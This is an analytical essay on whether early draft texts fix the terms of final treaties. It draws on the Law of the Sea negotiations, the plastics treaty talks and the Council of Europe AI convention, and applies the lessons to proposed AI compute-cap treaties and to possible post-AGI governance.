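The Second Committee's chairman recorded a deal whose main point, a 200-mile zone, coastal states had already won. Stevenson and Oxman reported after Caracas, before any chairman had drafted a text, that delegates had "all but formally agreed" on the zone. Counting only how many of the chairman's words survived would therefore give him too much credit.

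Coastal states also had a good alternative to a treaty, because they could declare zones by themselves. Oxman cites a European Community resolution on a 200-mile fishing zone from January 1977, five years before the convention existed. By Lake's count, the group of landlocked and "geographically disadvantaged" states had 49 members in 1975, just enough to block a two-thirds majority with 140 states voting. But blocking the treaty would not have stopped their neighbors from claiming the fish.

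In 1977, existing wording protected the landlocked states for a while. A compromise on fishing rights seemed close, but time ran out. According to the president's memorandum, the landlocked group then preferred to keep the old articles rather than accept an unfinished replacement. The chairman left them unchanged. The interests of coastal states prevailed later, in the final convention, which limits the right to part of the surplus, meaning fish that the coastal state can't catch itself.

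The exclusive economic zone mostly supports the view that power and interests decide the outcome. The chair's text may have had more influence on details such as the equity clause, which survived almost word for word. The clause gives judges very little guidance, which may be why delegates left it alone.

### Passage through straits

A wider territorial sea created a problem for navies and shipping companies. If each coast could claim 12 miles, any strait narrower than 24 miles would lose the strip of high seas down its middle. Ships would then have only the right of innocent passage, and the coastal state could stop any passage that was not innocent. Aircraft would have no right to fly over the strait.

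Maritime countries therefore wanted a stronger right, which the 1975 text called transit passage. AALCO, as the Asian-African committee is now known, describes some of the alternatives. Britain proposed a general right of transit. Denmark and Finland defined straits in almost the same way, but offered transit passage only in those more than six miles wide and innocent passage in the rest.

The Second Committee's chairman chose the general right. His Article 38 gave it to "all ships and aircraft", with no test of width, and his Article 43 ended with the sentence "There shall be no suspension of transit passage." The 1982 convention also defines the right in Article 38 and keeps the sentence on suspension unchanged in Article 44. Ships must still limit their activities to those of their "normal modes" of transit, which many navies interpret as allowing submarines to stay submerged.

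Very few provisions can have survived seven years of negotiation as well as those on straits, and their wording came from a group with a stake in the outcome. Stevenson and Oxman call this group, led by Britain and Fiji, "moderate", but Britain had also proposed a right of transit on its own. States along the straits now had to argue against a finished text that the chairman had endorsed. Spain tried to amend it as late as April 1982 and failed.

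This gives some support to the view that the drafter gains, even though the draft passed through a chairman's hands. The support is limited because maritime powers had made free transit a condition of accepting the wider territorial sea and the economic zone, and would presumably have insisted on it whatever the 1975 text contained. The choice of text may have mattered more for the Danish and Finnish proposal to treat the narrowest straits differently, which both sides might have tolerated. Once the chairman had left it out, anyone who wanted it had to reopen a central part of the package.

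### Mining the deep seabed

The disputed minerals were manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore that lie mostly at depths of 12,000 feet or more. Developing countries wanted an international Authority to mine them for everyone's benefit, while industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their companies.

Article 22 of Engo's 1975 text began with the sentence "Activities in the Area shall be conducted directly by the Authority." States and companies could take part if the Authority considered it appropriate, and the Authority had to form joint ventures for the first ten sites. The United States had suggested a different system during the session, in which a company would apply for two sites of equal size, and the Authority would take one and let the company mine the other. The Soviet Union also proposed dividing the seabed between the Authority and states. The Group of 77 rejected Pinto's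 version of such a system, and he removed it from his draft.

The 1982 convention dropped the 1975 wording and included the American proposal that the 1975 text had left out. The 1976 text had moved towards a system with room for both the Authority and companies, and the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee asked whether this was compatible with treating the minerals as the common heritage of mankind. Engo's 1977 text moved back towards the developing countries' position. Under the convention, a mining arm called the Enterprise would work some sites and states or companies would work others, and each applicant would offer an area large enough for two operations.

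Engo's rule on the Council did not last either. The 1982 convention requires three-quarters majorities for many important decisions and consensus for the most sensitive ones, which gives a minority more protection than even Pinto's text did.

The United States still rejected the result. President Reagan's government reviewed the draft in 1981 and asked for major changes to the mining rules. It did not get most of them, voted against the convention, and announced in July 1982 that it would not sign. It objected, among other things, to production limits, compulsory sales of technology, and a review procedure that could bind a country to amendments it had not accepted.

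American companies had a partial alternative to the convention. In July 1978, while Njenga and Koh were still looking for a compromise, the House of Representatives voted 312 to 80 for a bill to license seabed mining, and Congress enacted such a law in 1980. Like the United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign the convention. By late 1993 it had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the governments that could fund it or whose companies might mine the seabed.

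Governments solved this with a second treaty in July 1994. They called it an agreement on implementing the mining part of the convention, though it disapplied several of the provisions it was supposed to implement:

| Issue | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling linked to growth in demand for nickel | No ceiling |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it can't buy it elsewhere | No compulsory sale |
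| Enterprise's first site | States must provide the money | States have no such duty, and the Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| Review | Amendments could bind states that had not ratified them | These provisions do not apply |

Where the two treaties conflict, the 1994 agreement prevails. It also reserved a Council seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, in case the United States joined. The United States signed the agreement but has never ratified either treaty.

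The seabed mining negotiations give the clearest support in the conference for the view that power decides outcomes. A chairman wrote the first text, revised it twice, and had a majority of states behind much of what he wrote. The countries with the money and technology to mine refused to take part, and twelve years later they got most of the changes they wanted. This was partly because metal prices had fallen, commercial mining looked distant, and many governments had lost their enthusiasm for planned economies. Even so, the chairman's drafting advantage had little value if it disappeared once the losing side stayed away.

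Some of the 1975 text did survive. Engo's Article 3 included the principle that the seabed's resources are "the common heritage of mankind", which also appears in the convention and is reaffirmed in the 1994 agreement. However, the UN General Assembly had already declared the principle in 1970, so its survival is weak evidence of Engo's influence.

### What a chair knows and controls

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg made the best-known argument that chairs have influence of their own. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), he starts from why states appoint one. Negotiators hide what they would accept, because admitting it invites others to demand it. They also need someone to organize a crowded agenda. A chair who solves these problems gains two resources that the parties lack.

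The first is private information, since parties will tell a chair in confidence what they would not tell each other. In the earlier inspection example, suppose D would settle for as few as 5 inspections a year and R would accept as many as 8, but neither knows the other's limit. A chair who has spoken to both can propose any number from 5 to 8 and get an agreement. If the chair's own government prefers many inspections, the chair can propose 8 and plausibly say that nothing else will work.

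A chair's other resource is control of procedure, which includes deciding when to meet in small groups, whose amendments go into the next version and when to end discussion. At the Law of the Sea conference, the Second Committee kept no records of its informal meetings, so its chairman was probably best placed to judge which amendments had enough support.

Tallberg compares chairs in the European Union, in world trade talks and at UN environmental conferences. He finds that chairs helped states reach agreements they might otherwise have missed, and that chairs could steer the talks towards the agreements they themselves preferred. He expects a chair to have less choice over the agreement when everyone must consent, because a chair who needs only a majority can leave out an unhappy minority.

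Sceptics doubt that the information is so private. In a 1999 study of officials who try to broker deals between European governments, Andrew Moravcsik argued that states usually know enough about one another to manage without such help. A government with a large foreign ministry may not need a chair to learn what its neighbours want. If so, Tallberg's argument should hold best in talks with many small delegations and technical subjects, which describes the Law of the Sea conference fairly well.

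Tallberg also can't use his case studies to compare two chairs in the same talks. The rotating presidency of the EU's Council comes closer to allowing that comparison, because a state's turn doesn't depend on its power. Robert Thomson found in 2008 that legislation came out closer to the position of the state that held the presidency when the Council adopted it. This supports Tallberg, though the same pattern could appear if presidencies sped up the laws they liked and left the others to their successors.

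Engo had both of Tallberg's resources and used them openly. The conference responded by restricting his powers, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. Chairs can probably gain more by making small choices that nobody has a strong reason to challenge.

### The plastics treaty talks

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution since 2022. Their chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, wrote texts at two successive sessions, and delegates treated the two texts very differently.

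The chair issued his first text on 1 December 2024 in Busan, South Korea. It kept many options and brackets, and delegates agreed to use it as the starting point when they resumed in Geneva in August 2025. With the Geneva session almost over and little progress made, he produced a shorter text on 13 August that made many of the choices for them. It contained no limit on plastic production, though the European Union and many other countries wanted at least to keep that option open. Oil-producing states, which opposed such a limit, also found the text unacceptable. He issued a revised version early on 15 August, but the delegates of 184 countries left without accepting either August draft as a basis for negotiation.

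The chairmen's texts of 1975 also reflected choices and annoyed people. But the Law of the Sea conference had asked for them beforehand, and delegates had ten months to study them before the next session. At the plastics talks in Geneva in 2025, delegates had a day or two and were supposed to finish a treaty, so a government that let the text pass risked being bound by it. The Law of the Sea conference could also vote in the end, which gave small minorities a reason to bargain over the chairman's wording. Governments in the plastics talks have never settled whether they may vote on substance, so each opposing camp could expect to block a text it disliked.

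Vayas resigned that October. The committee still had no treaty when it elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him in February 2026. The August 2025 drafts had no agreed status, and the Busan text was the last one delegates had accepted as a starting point. Cordano could still use wording from the August drafts in his own text, as Engo did with Pinto's.

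## Whether early proposals for post-AGI governance act as first drafts

Nobody has negotiated a treaty for a world in which AI can do most intellectual work as well as people, but governments have finished one binding treaty on today's AI. Five versions of it are public, so anyone can check how much of the first draft remained in the final text.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organization separate from the European Union, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights and writes treaties that countries outside Europe can join. From 2022 to 2024, one of its committees negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which obliges governments to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI.

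The committee's chair wrote the first draft, so this was a chair's text, but he had earlier material to work from. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews, an earlier committee had spent two years on preparation. In December 2021 that committee published a paper on possible elements of a treaty, which outlined the building blocks of the final convention.

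Delegates argued most about scope, meaning whose use of AI the treaty covers. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and left out only national defence. The chair kept both rules in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The rules then changed in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, and in the final text:

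| Version | Private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 and January 2023 | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Only defence left out |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned in the scope article | Not mentioned in the scope article, but named elsewhere as grounds for limiting the treaty's principles |
| December 2023 | Three options | Four options on security, and one text that leaves out defence |
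| Final text, 2024 | Each state must address the risks and declare how | States need not apply the treaty to national security, and defence is left out |

The chair made the first of these changes himself. In the July draft he put an asterisk beside every provision the committee had not yet discussed, including the scope article. Read literally, his new article still covered companies, because it applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights. He may have hoped delegates would accept it more easily if it didn't mention companies.

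They didn't accept it. In the December draft, his approach was only the first of three options. The second placed the full duties on public authorities and asked states to take "appropriate steps" about private companies. The third covered everyone but let states deal with companies "progressively". The final article combines the second and third options, with one rule for public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, and a looser duty to address "risks and impacts" from other private actors.

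The declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show how much freedom the treaty leaves parties in dealing with private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which it passed in 2024. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

### Who forced the changes

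The United States was only an observer at the Council of Europe and had no vote, but the rule on companies changed mainly because of American objections. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States and allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out that the treaty would have had less reach without their signatures. American technology companies also wanted the treaty not to apply to private companies. SIIA, a trade association, and two other groups asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to support binding duties on the private sector.

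The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always thought it should cover them. Hoxtell attributes the result to American influence. But the EU gave up little, because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway, and many EU governments cared more about attracting signatories than about strict rules.

American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted during the debate on the AI Act that national security was outside the EU's powers. They gave the European Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the Americans gave way.

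The zero draft had therefore suited the EU on companies and the United States on national security, but the final text suited the other side on each issue. Each side prevailed where its own institutions would not let it accept the draft. The Biden administration could not promise rules for companies that Congress had not passed, and the Commission could not go beyond its mandate. This fits the view that power and interests decide the outcome, although here the power came from being unable to concede.

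Counting reused words would give a misleading picture of the national security article. One of the December options exempted security activities "if" states conducted them in line with international law and with respect for democratic institutions. The final article keeps 20 consecutive words from this option but makes lawful conduct an "understanding" instead of a condition. The final wording is arguably weaker, because under the December option a state that broke international law could have lost the exemption, though Hoxtell reports it as a victory for campaign groups.

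Some other parts of the zero draft fared better. The final treaty still covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and people must still be told when they are dealing with a machine. The chair's outright bans, on uses such as social scoring, were gone by January 2023. Under the final treaty, governments are only expected to be able to ban or suspend certain uses. The definition of an AI system came from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, rather than from the zero draft. Companies had asked negotiators to follow the OECD's definition, and the December draft adopted it almost word for word.

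Only states took part in the detailed drafting, and the group's papers were classified, so the public versions don't show who wrote each option. It is also too early to know what the compromise achieved. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

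### Treaties that nobody has asked for

Some researchers have written whole treaties before any government opened talks. Miotti (2023) drafted a 14-article treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while at Conjecture, an AI company. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted another, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

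Both would limit how much computing a developer may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Regulation or monitoring above | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds human level in most or all domains | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
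| Who governs | An agency to be negotiated later | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| How states check on one another | Each reports its own chips, with rules on inspection to follow | They locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect data centers |
| Research on better algorithms | No specific ban | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence |

Under these definitions, a system that beat people in nine fields out of ten would be a superintelligence in Miotti's text but not in the later one. Miotti's text also bans "human-level" AI, defined as AI that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Someone could reasonably argue that systems on sale in 2026 already do this.

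Both drafts set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the later one is less strict if algorithms have improved as fast as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests. According to that estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, or to a ninth over two years. A model trained at the limit in 2025 would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. To be as strict as Miotti's limit was when he wrote it, the later draft would have needed a limit of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

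The later group may or may not have taken the number from Miotti. They say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they chose a cautious figure slightly below the scale of some recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴. Either way, anchoring should work best on numbers like this, because negotiators will have no obvious figure of their own, though this is an inference from experiments on prices. Both drafts would let states change the limits, which Miotti expected to fall.

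### What the drafts borrow

Miotti's stated models are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and another draft AI treaty from 2023. Miotti's draft clearly borrows from the nuclear treaty, which commits its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. Article IX of the draft does the same for an AI arms race. The nuclear treaty also called for a conference in Geneva after five years to check that members were realizing "the purposes of the Preamble". Article X of the draft repeats the phrase and the city but requires a conference every year.

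His article on disputes closely follows the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five of the six parts of his definition of artificial intelligence come almost word for word from a defense law that the US Congress passed in 2018. If governments worked from this text, they would be debating definitions that congressional staff wrote for the Pentagon.

Scher and colleagues borrow methods more than wording. They compare their proposed limits on research to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and they would control chip exports as governments already control exports of other sensitive technology. Their Executive Council shares its name with the body that supervises the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that body has 41 members and theirs would start with two. They explain that the council should reflect who actually has to agree. They also propose reaching the full agreement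 in stages, because arms control has usually developed that way.

They expected no government to adopt the text soon. They wrote that the political will did not exist, and they offered the agreement as a direction for research and policy.

### Proposals for a world after AGI

Both drafts are meant to prevent or at least delay superintelligence. A treaty for a world after AGI would cover what happens if governments don't stop superintelligence or eventually decide to allow it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) discusses such problems, including who may claim resources in space and how people should treat digital minds, but it contains no treaty articles.

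The two kinds of proposal overlap slightly. Miotti's text includes a one-sentence article on sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world, which leaves all the details to later talks. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might want to solve problems such as unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. Neither text has rules for a world in which AI does most of the work.

None of these texts is a first draft yet, because nobody has put one before negotiators as a basis for talks. The worry is that one might become a first draft later, even though its ideas are out of date or were never good. Suppose that in 2026, when nobody knows whether any AI system has interests the law should protect, a researcher writes, "No Party shall recognize an AI system as a legal person." Ten years later, negotiators in a hurry copy the sentence into a treaty, and changing it then requires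 the consent of governments that have come to rely on it.

Regulators of new technology face a related problem that Hoxtell calls the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, they can't tell what it will do. If they wait to find out, businesses and habits form around it and make it harder to regulate. For treaties, this means that early texts are the easiest to write but also the most likely to be wrong.

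### Four conditions

Judging by the treaties for which drafts and records survive, an early text is likely to fix later terms only if four conditions hold:

1. A forum exists, meaning a body with a mandate to negotiate an agreement on the subject.
2. That forum adopts the text as its basis.
3. Time is short, so delegates can't easily write another.
4. Changes are costly, because of the voting rule or the trouble of reopening a bargain.

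This list is an inference from trade, environmental and security treaties. Nobody has tested it on AI, and the cases behind it are few.

| Text | Forum | Adopted as the basis | Time short | Changes costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbarton Oaks proposals for the UN Charter, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes, about two months | Yes, two thirds of the votes |
| Council of Europe zero draft, 2022 | Yes | Yes, after revision | Partly, about a year of serious talks | Not for the United States or the EU |
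| Draft AI treaties of 2023 and 2025 | No | No | Not yet | No |
| Proposals for a world after AGI | No | No | Not yet | No |

The UN Charter met all four conditions, and much of the opening text lasted. The AI convention met the first two, but its scope clause still changed because the other delegations were willing to rewrite it to keep the United States, which in turn accepted an exemption to avoid losing the EU. Even meeting all four conditions may not be enough to preserve a clause if a state that the others need dislikes it. The Baruch Plan had a forum and a text, but the Soviet Union could refuse both.

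Any one proposal is unlikely to meet all four conditions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments open talks on a post-AGI treaty in the next ten years, that a given proposal then has a 10% chance of becoming the basis for those talks, and that the last two conditions each have a 50% chance of holding. The chance that the proposal meets all four is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

But negotiators have to start from something. If they have an 80% chance of starting from one of the existing texts, the chance that some early text becomes fixed is 4%. These percentages are invented, but they are a reason to worry less about any particular paper and more about what all the early papers have in common, such as a definition or a number.

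The calculation also treats the conditions as independent, which they probably aren't. A serious accident could lead governments to set up a forum with a deadline of a few weeks, and could also make everyone afraid to reopen what they had agreed. The forum would probably use whatever text was ready. This is a guess, but the Law of the Sea chairmen did much the same in 1975, when they had less than three weeks to write their texts.

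### What governments have put on the table

The closest thing to a forum for a treaty on very advanced AI is a dialogue between the United States and China. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and to a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the two governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

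US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, but he did not mention drafting a treaty.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. On the same visit Trump told a summit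 of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation of superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

Reporters covering these meetings described spoken understandings and plans for more talks, but no treaty text. A government could have proposed a draft privately or in another forum. On the public evidence, the dialogue does not meet the second condition, and it only partly meets the first because nobody has announced a mandate to negotiate an agreement.

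The Shenzhen understanding shows how much a first drafter might decide. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent's version, in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first part would require a person to take part in a decision to jam one radar, while the second would let an officer leave that decision to a machine. The same report quotes China's state news agency, whose account of Xi's words mentions only keeping AI "under human control". Whoever first turns the understanding into a treaty article will have to choose between these meanings, and the other side may not think the choice is worth contesting.

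The two governments don't use the same name for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese agency's account of the November meeting, Xi still talked about AI. If a later treaty applies only to superintelligence, its drafters will have to define the term, and the drafts of 2023 and 2025 are among the few places to look for a definition in treaty form.

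### Drafting now

Scher and colleagues argue for having a text ready to negotiate, because they expect leaders who become alarmed about AI to want to act quickly. They also think delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, since there will be more chips in more places and governments may build secret data centers.

The Law of the Sea conference supports the point about having a draft ready, at least for subjects on which a chair is looking for wording. Writing treaty articles also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an essay. Miotti's draft depends on inspections of data centers, but it leaves the question of who would do them to a future negotiation because he had no answer that states would obviously accept.

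But if states take up a prepared text during a crisis, nobody will have time to correct it. The 2025 draft depends on facts about how companies train AI now, and it mostly controls training. According to the proposal, once a dangerous system exists, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive measures, so the agreement would work if states adopted it immediately but might not later. A text for a world after AGI would depend on many more guesses, including who owns the AI systems, how many there are and whether they have interests of their own.

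### Waiting

A party that waits will know more and may lose little. In the bargaining experiments, late first offers led to more creative agreements and did not seem to hurt the side that made them. A government that publishes nothing also avoids revealing its priorities or having a rival reject an idea because of who wrote it. These are inferences from simple negotiations and opinion studies, in which nothing like AI was changing the parties' positions while they waited.

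That difference matters because waiting may change who has power. If one country gets far ahead in AI, it may do well without any treaty, and the others will have to accept roughly what it offers. A clause on sharing the benefits of AI is probably easier to get before countries know which of them will pay.

Waiting doesn't guarantee that negotiators will start from scratch. Lawyers in a hurry copy earlier texts. The Trans-Pacific Partnership reused language from American investment chapters, and Miotti's draft reused language from the nuclear treaty. If nobody has written good treaty articles for a world after AGI, negotiators may well use rules made for nuclear weapons or the seabed, which would be more mature but address different problems.

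### Publishing alternatives with review dates

A third approach is to publish several versions of each important clause, explain what facts each one assumes, and set a date for looking at it again. For the clause on legal persons, the alternatives might be:

- No Party shall recognize an AI system as a legal person.
- Each Party shall decide for itself whether to do so.
- No Party shall do so before a conference in 2035 has reviewed the evidence.

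A delegate who sees all three knows there is a choice, which a single text can hide. The AI convention gives this some support. Its delegates had three options on companies and used parts of two in the final convention, which both the EU and the United States signed. Presenting several options seems better than a single draft for questions that depend on facts nobody has yet, though one good draft is probably more useful for technical matters, such as how to count chips.

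A list of options still sets the agenda. By December 2023, every option on national security in the AI convention gave states some form of exemption, so the position the Americans had argued for was no longer on the list. The three clauses above all assume that legal personhood is the right question. Someone who cared about how people treat AI systems, whatever their legal status, would have to add that subject to the draft.

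Review dates have a weakness too, since they protect much less well against an immature idea than expiry dates do. Suppose ten states have a treaty, any change needs seven votes, and six of the states want to drop a clause. On the review date they fall one vote short, and the clause stays. If the clause instead expires on that date unless seven states renew it, the four that like it can't save it. Miotti's yearly conference is only a review, so his limits would stay in force if it agreed on nothing.

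An expiry date creates a different danger, because a state that would do well without the rule can wait for the deadline and ask for better terms. After AGI, that state would probably be the country with the most advanced AI, which the clause may have been meant to restrain. A treaty on AI could automatically extend the old terms for a few months, much as the UN Security Council sometimes votes to extend a peacekeeping mission, but each extension would also keep an outdated rule in force a little longer.
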